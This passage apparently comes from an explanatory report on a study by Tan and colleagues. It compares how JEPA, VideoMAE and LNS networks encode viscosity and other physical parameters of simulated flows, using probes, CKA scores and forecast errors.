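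With all the labels, the JEPA had about half the error of the other two. But viscosity was easy to recover from every network, and with a tenth of the labels the three were nearly equal. The ranking depended more on the probe than on the objective. LNS was slightly behind VideoMAE with the attentive probe and far behind it with the linear one. Even with the linear probe, LNS's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true viscosities, so they were mostly in the right order but shifted. No linear probe gave usable estimates far outside the training range.

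The JEPA's advantage over LNS also varied between equations. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid with shock waves, R² for the parameter was 0.67 with the JEPA and 0.20 with LNS. For wave speed it was 0.59 with the JEPA and 0.48 with LNS, and for the heat equation neither network did much better than guessing the mean. The JEPA encoded viscosity better than LNS without losing accuracy on the local state of the flow, for which Tan and colleagues measured an R² of 0.99 with the JEPA and 0.96 with LNS.

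VideoMAE and the JEPA differ in more than their training targets. VideoMAE divides the flow into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and the JEPA into a 16 × 16 grid, so the JEPA's probe has finer spatial information. The CKA scores also don't group the networks by target, since the JEPA scored 0.80 with LNS but only 0.14 with VideoMAE. VideoMAE's low score may have little to do with physics, because time position within a clip accounted for 94.5% of the variance in the leading directions of its averaged activations.

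Although the JEPA encoded viscosity better than LNS, its encodings led to less accurate forecasts. When Tan and colleagues trained a predictor on them and ran it forward, its relative error was 0.086 on the two-dimensional flow and 0.363 on a two-dimensional wave, compared with 0.059 and 0.354 for LNS. Both systems received the physical parameters as separate inputs, so a precise encoding of viscosity may have added little that the predictor needed.

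Tan and colleagues suggest another cause. Between consecutive steps, the physical state of the flow changed direction by an average of 31°, while its JEPA encoding turned by about 60°. When they kept the JEPA frozen and trained a small additional network to make the encoding's turns match those of the physical state, the forecast errors fell to 0.040 and 0.143.
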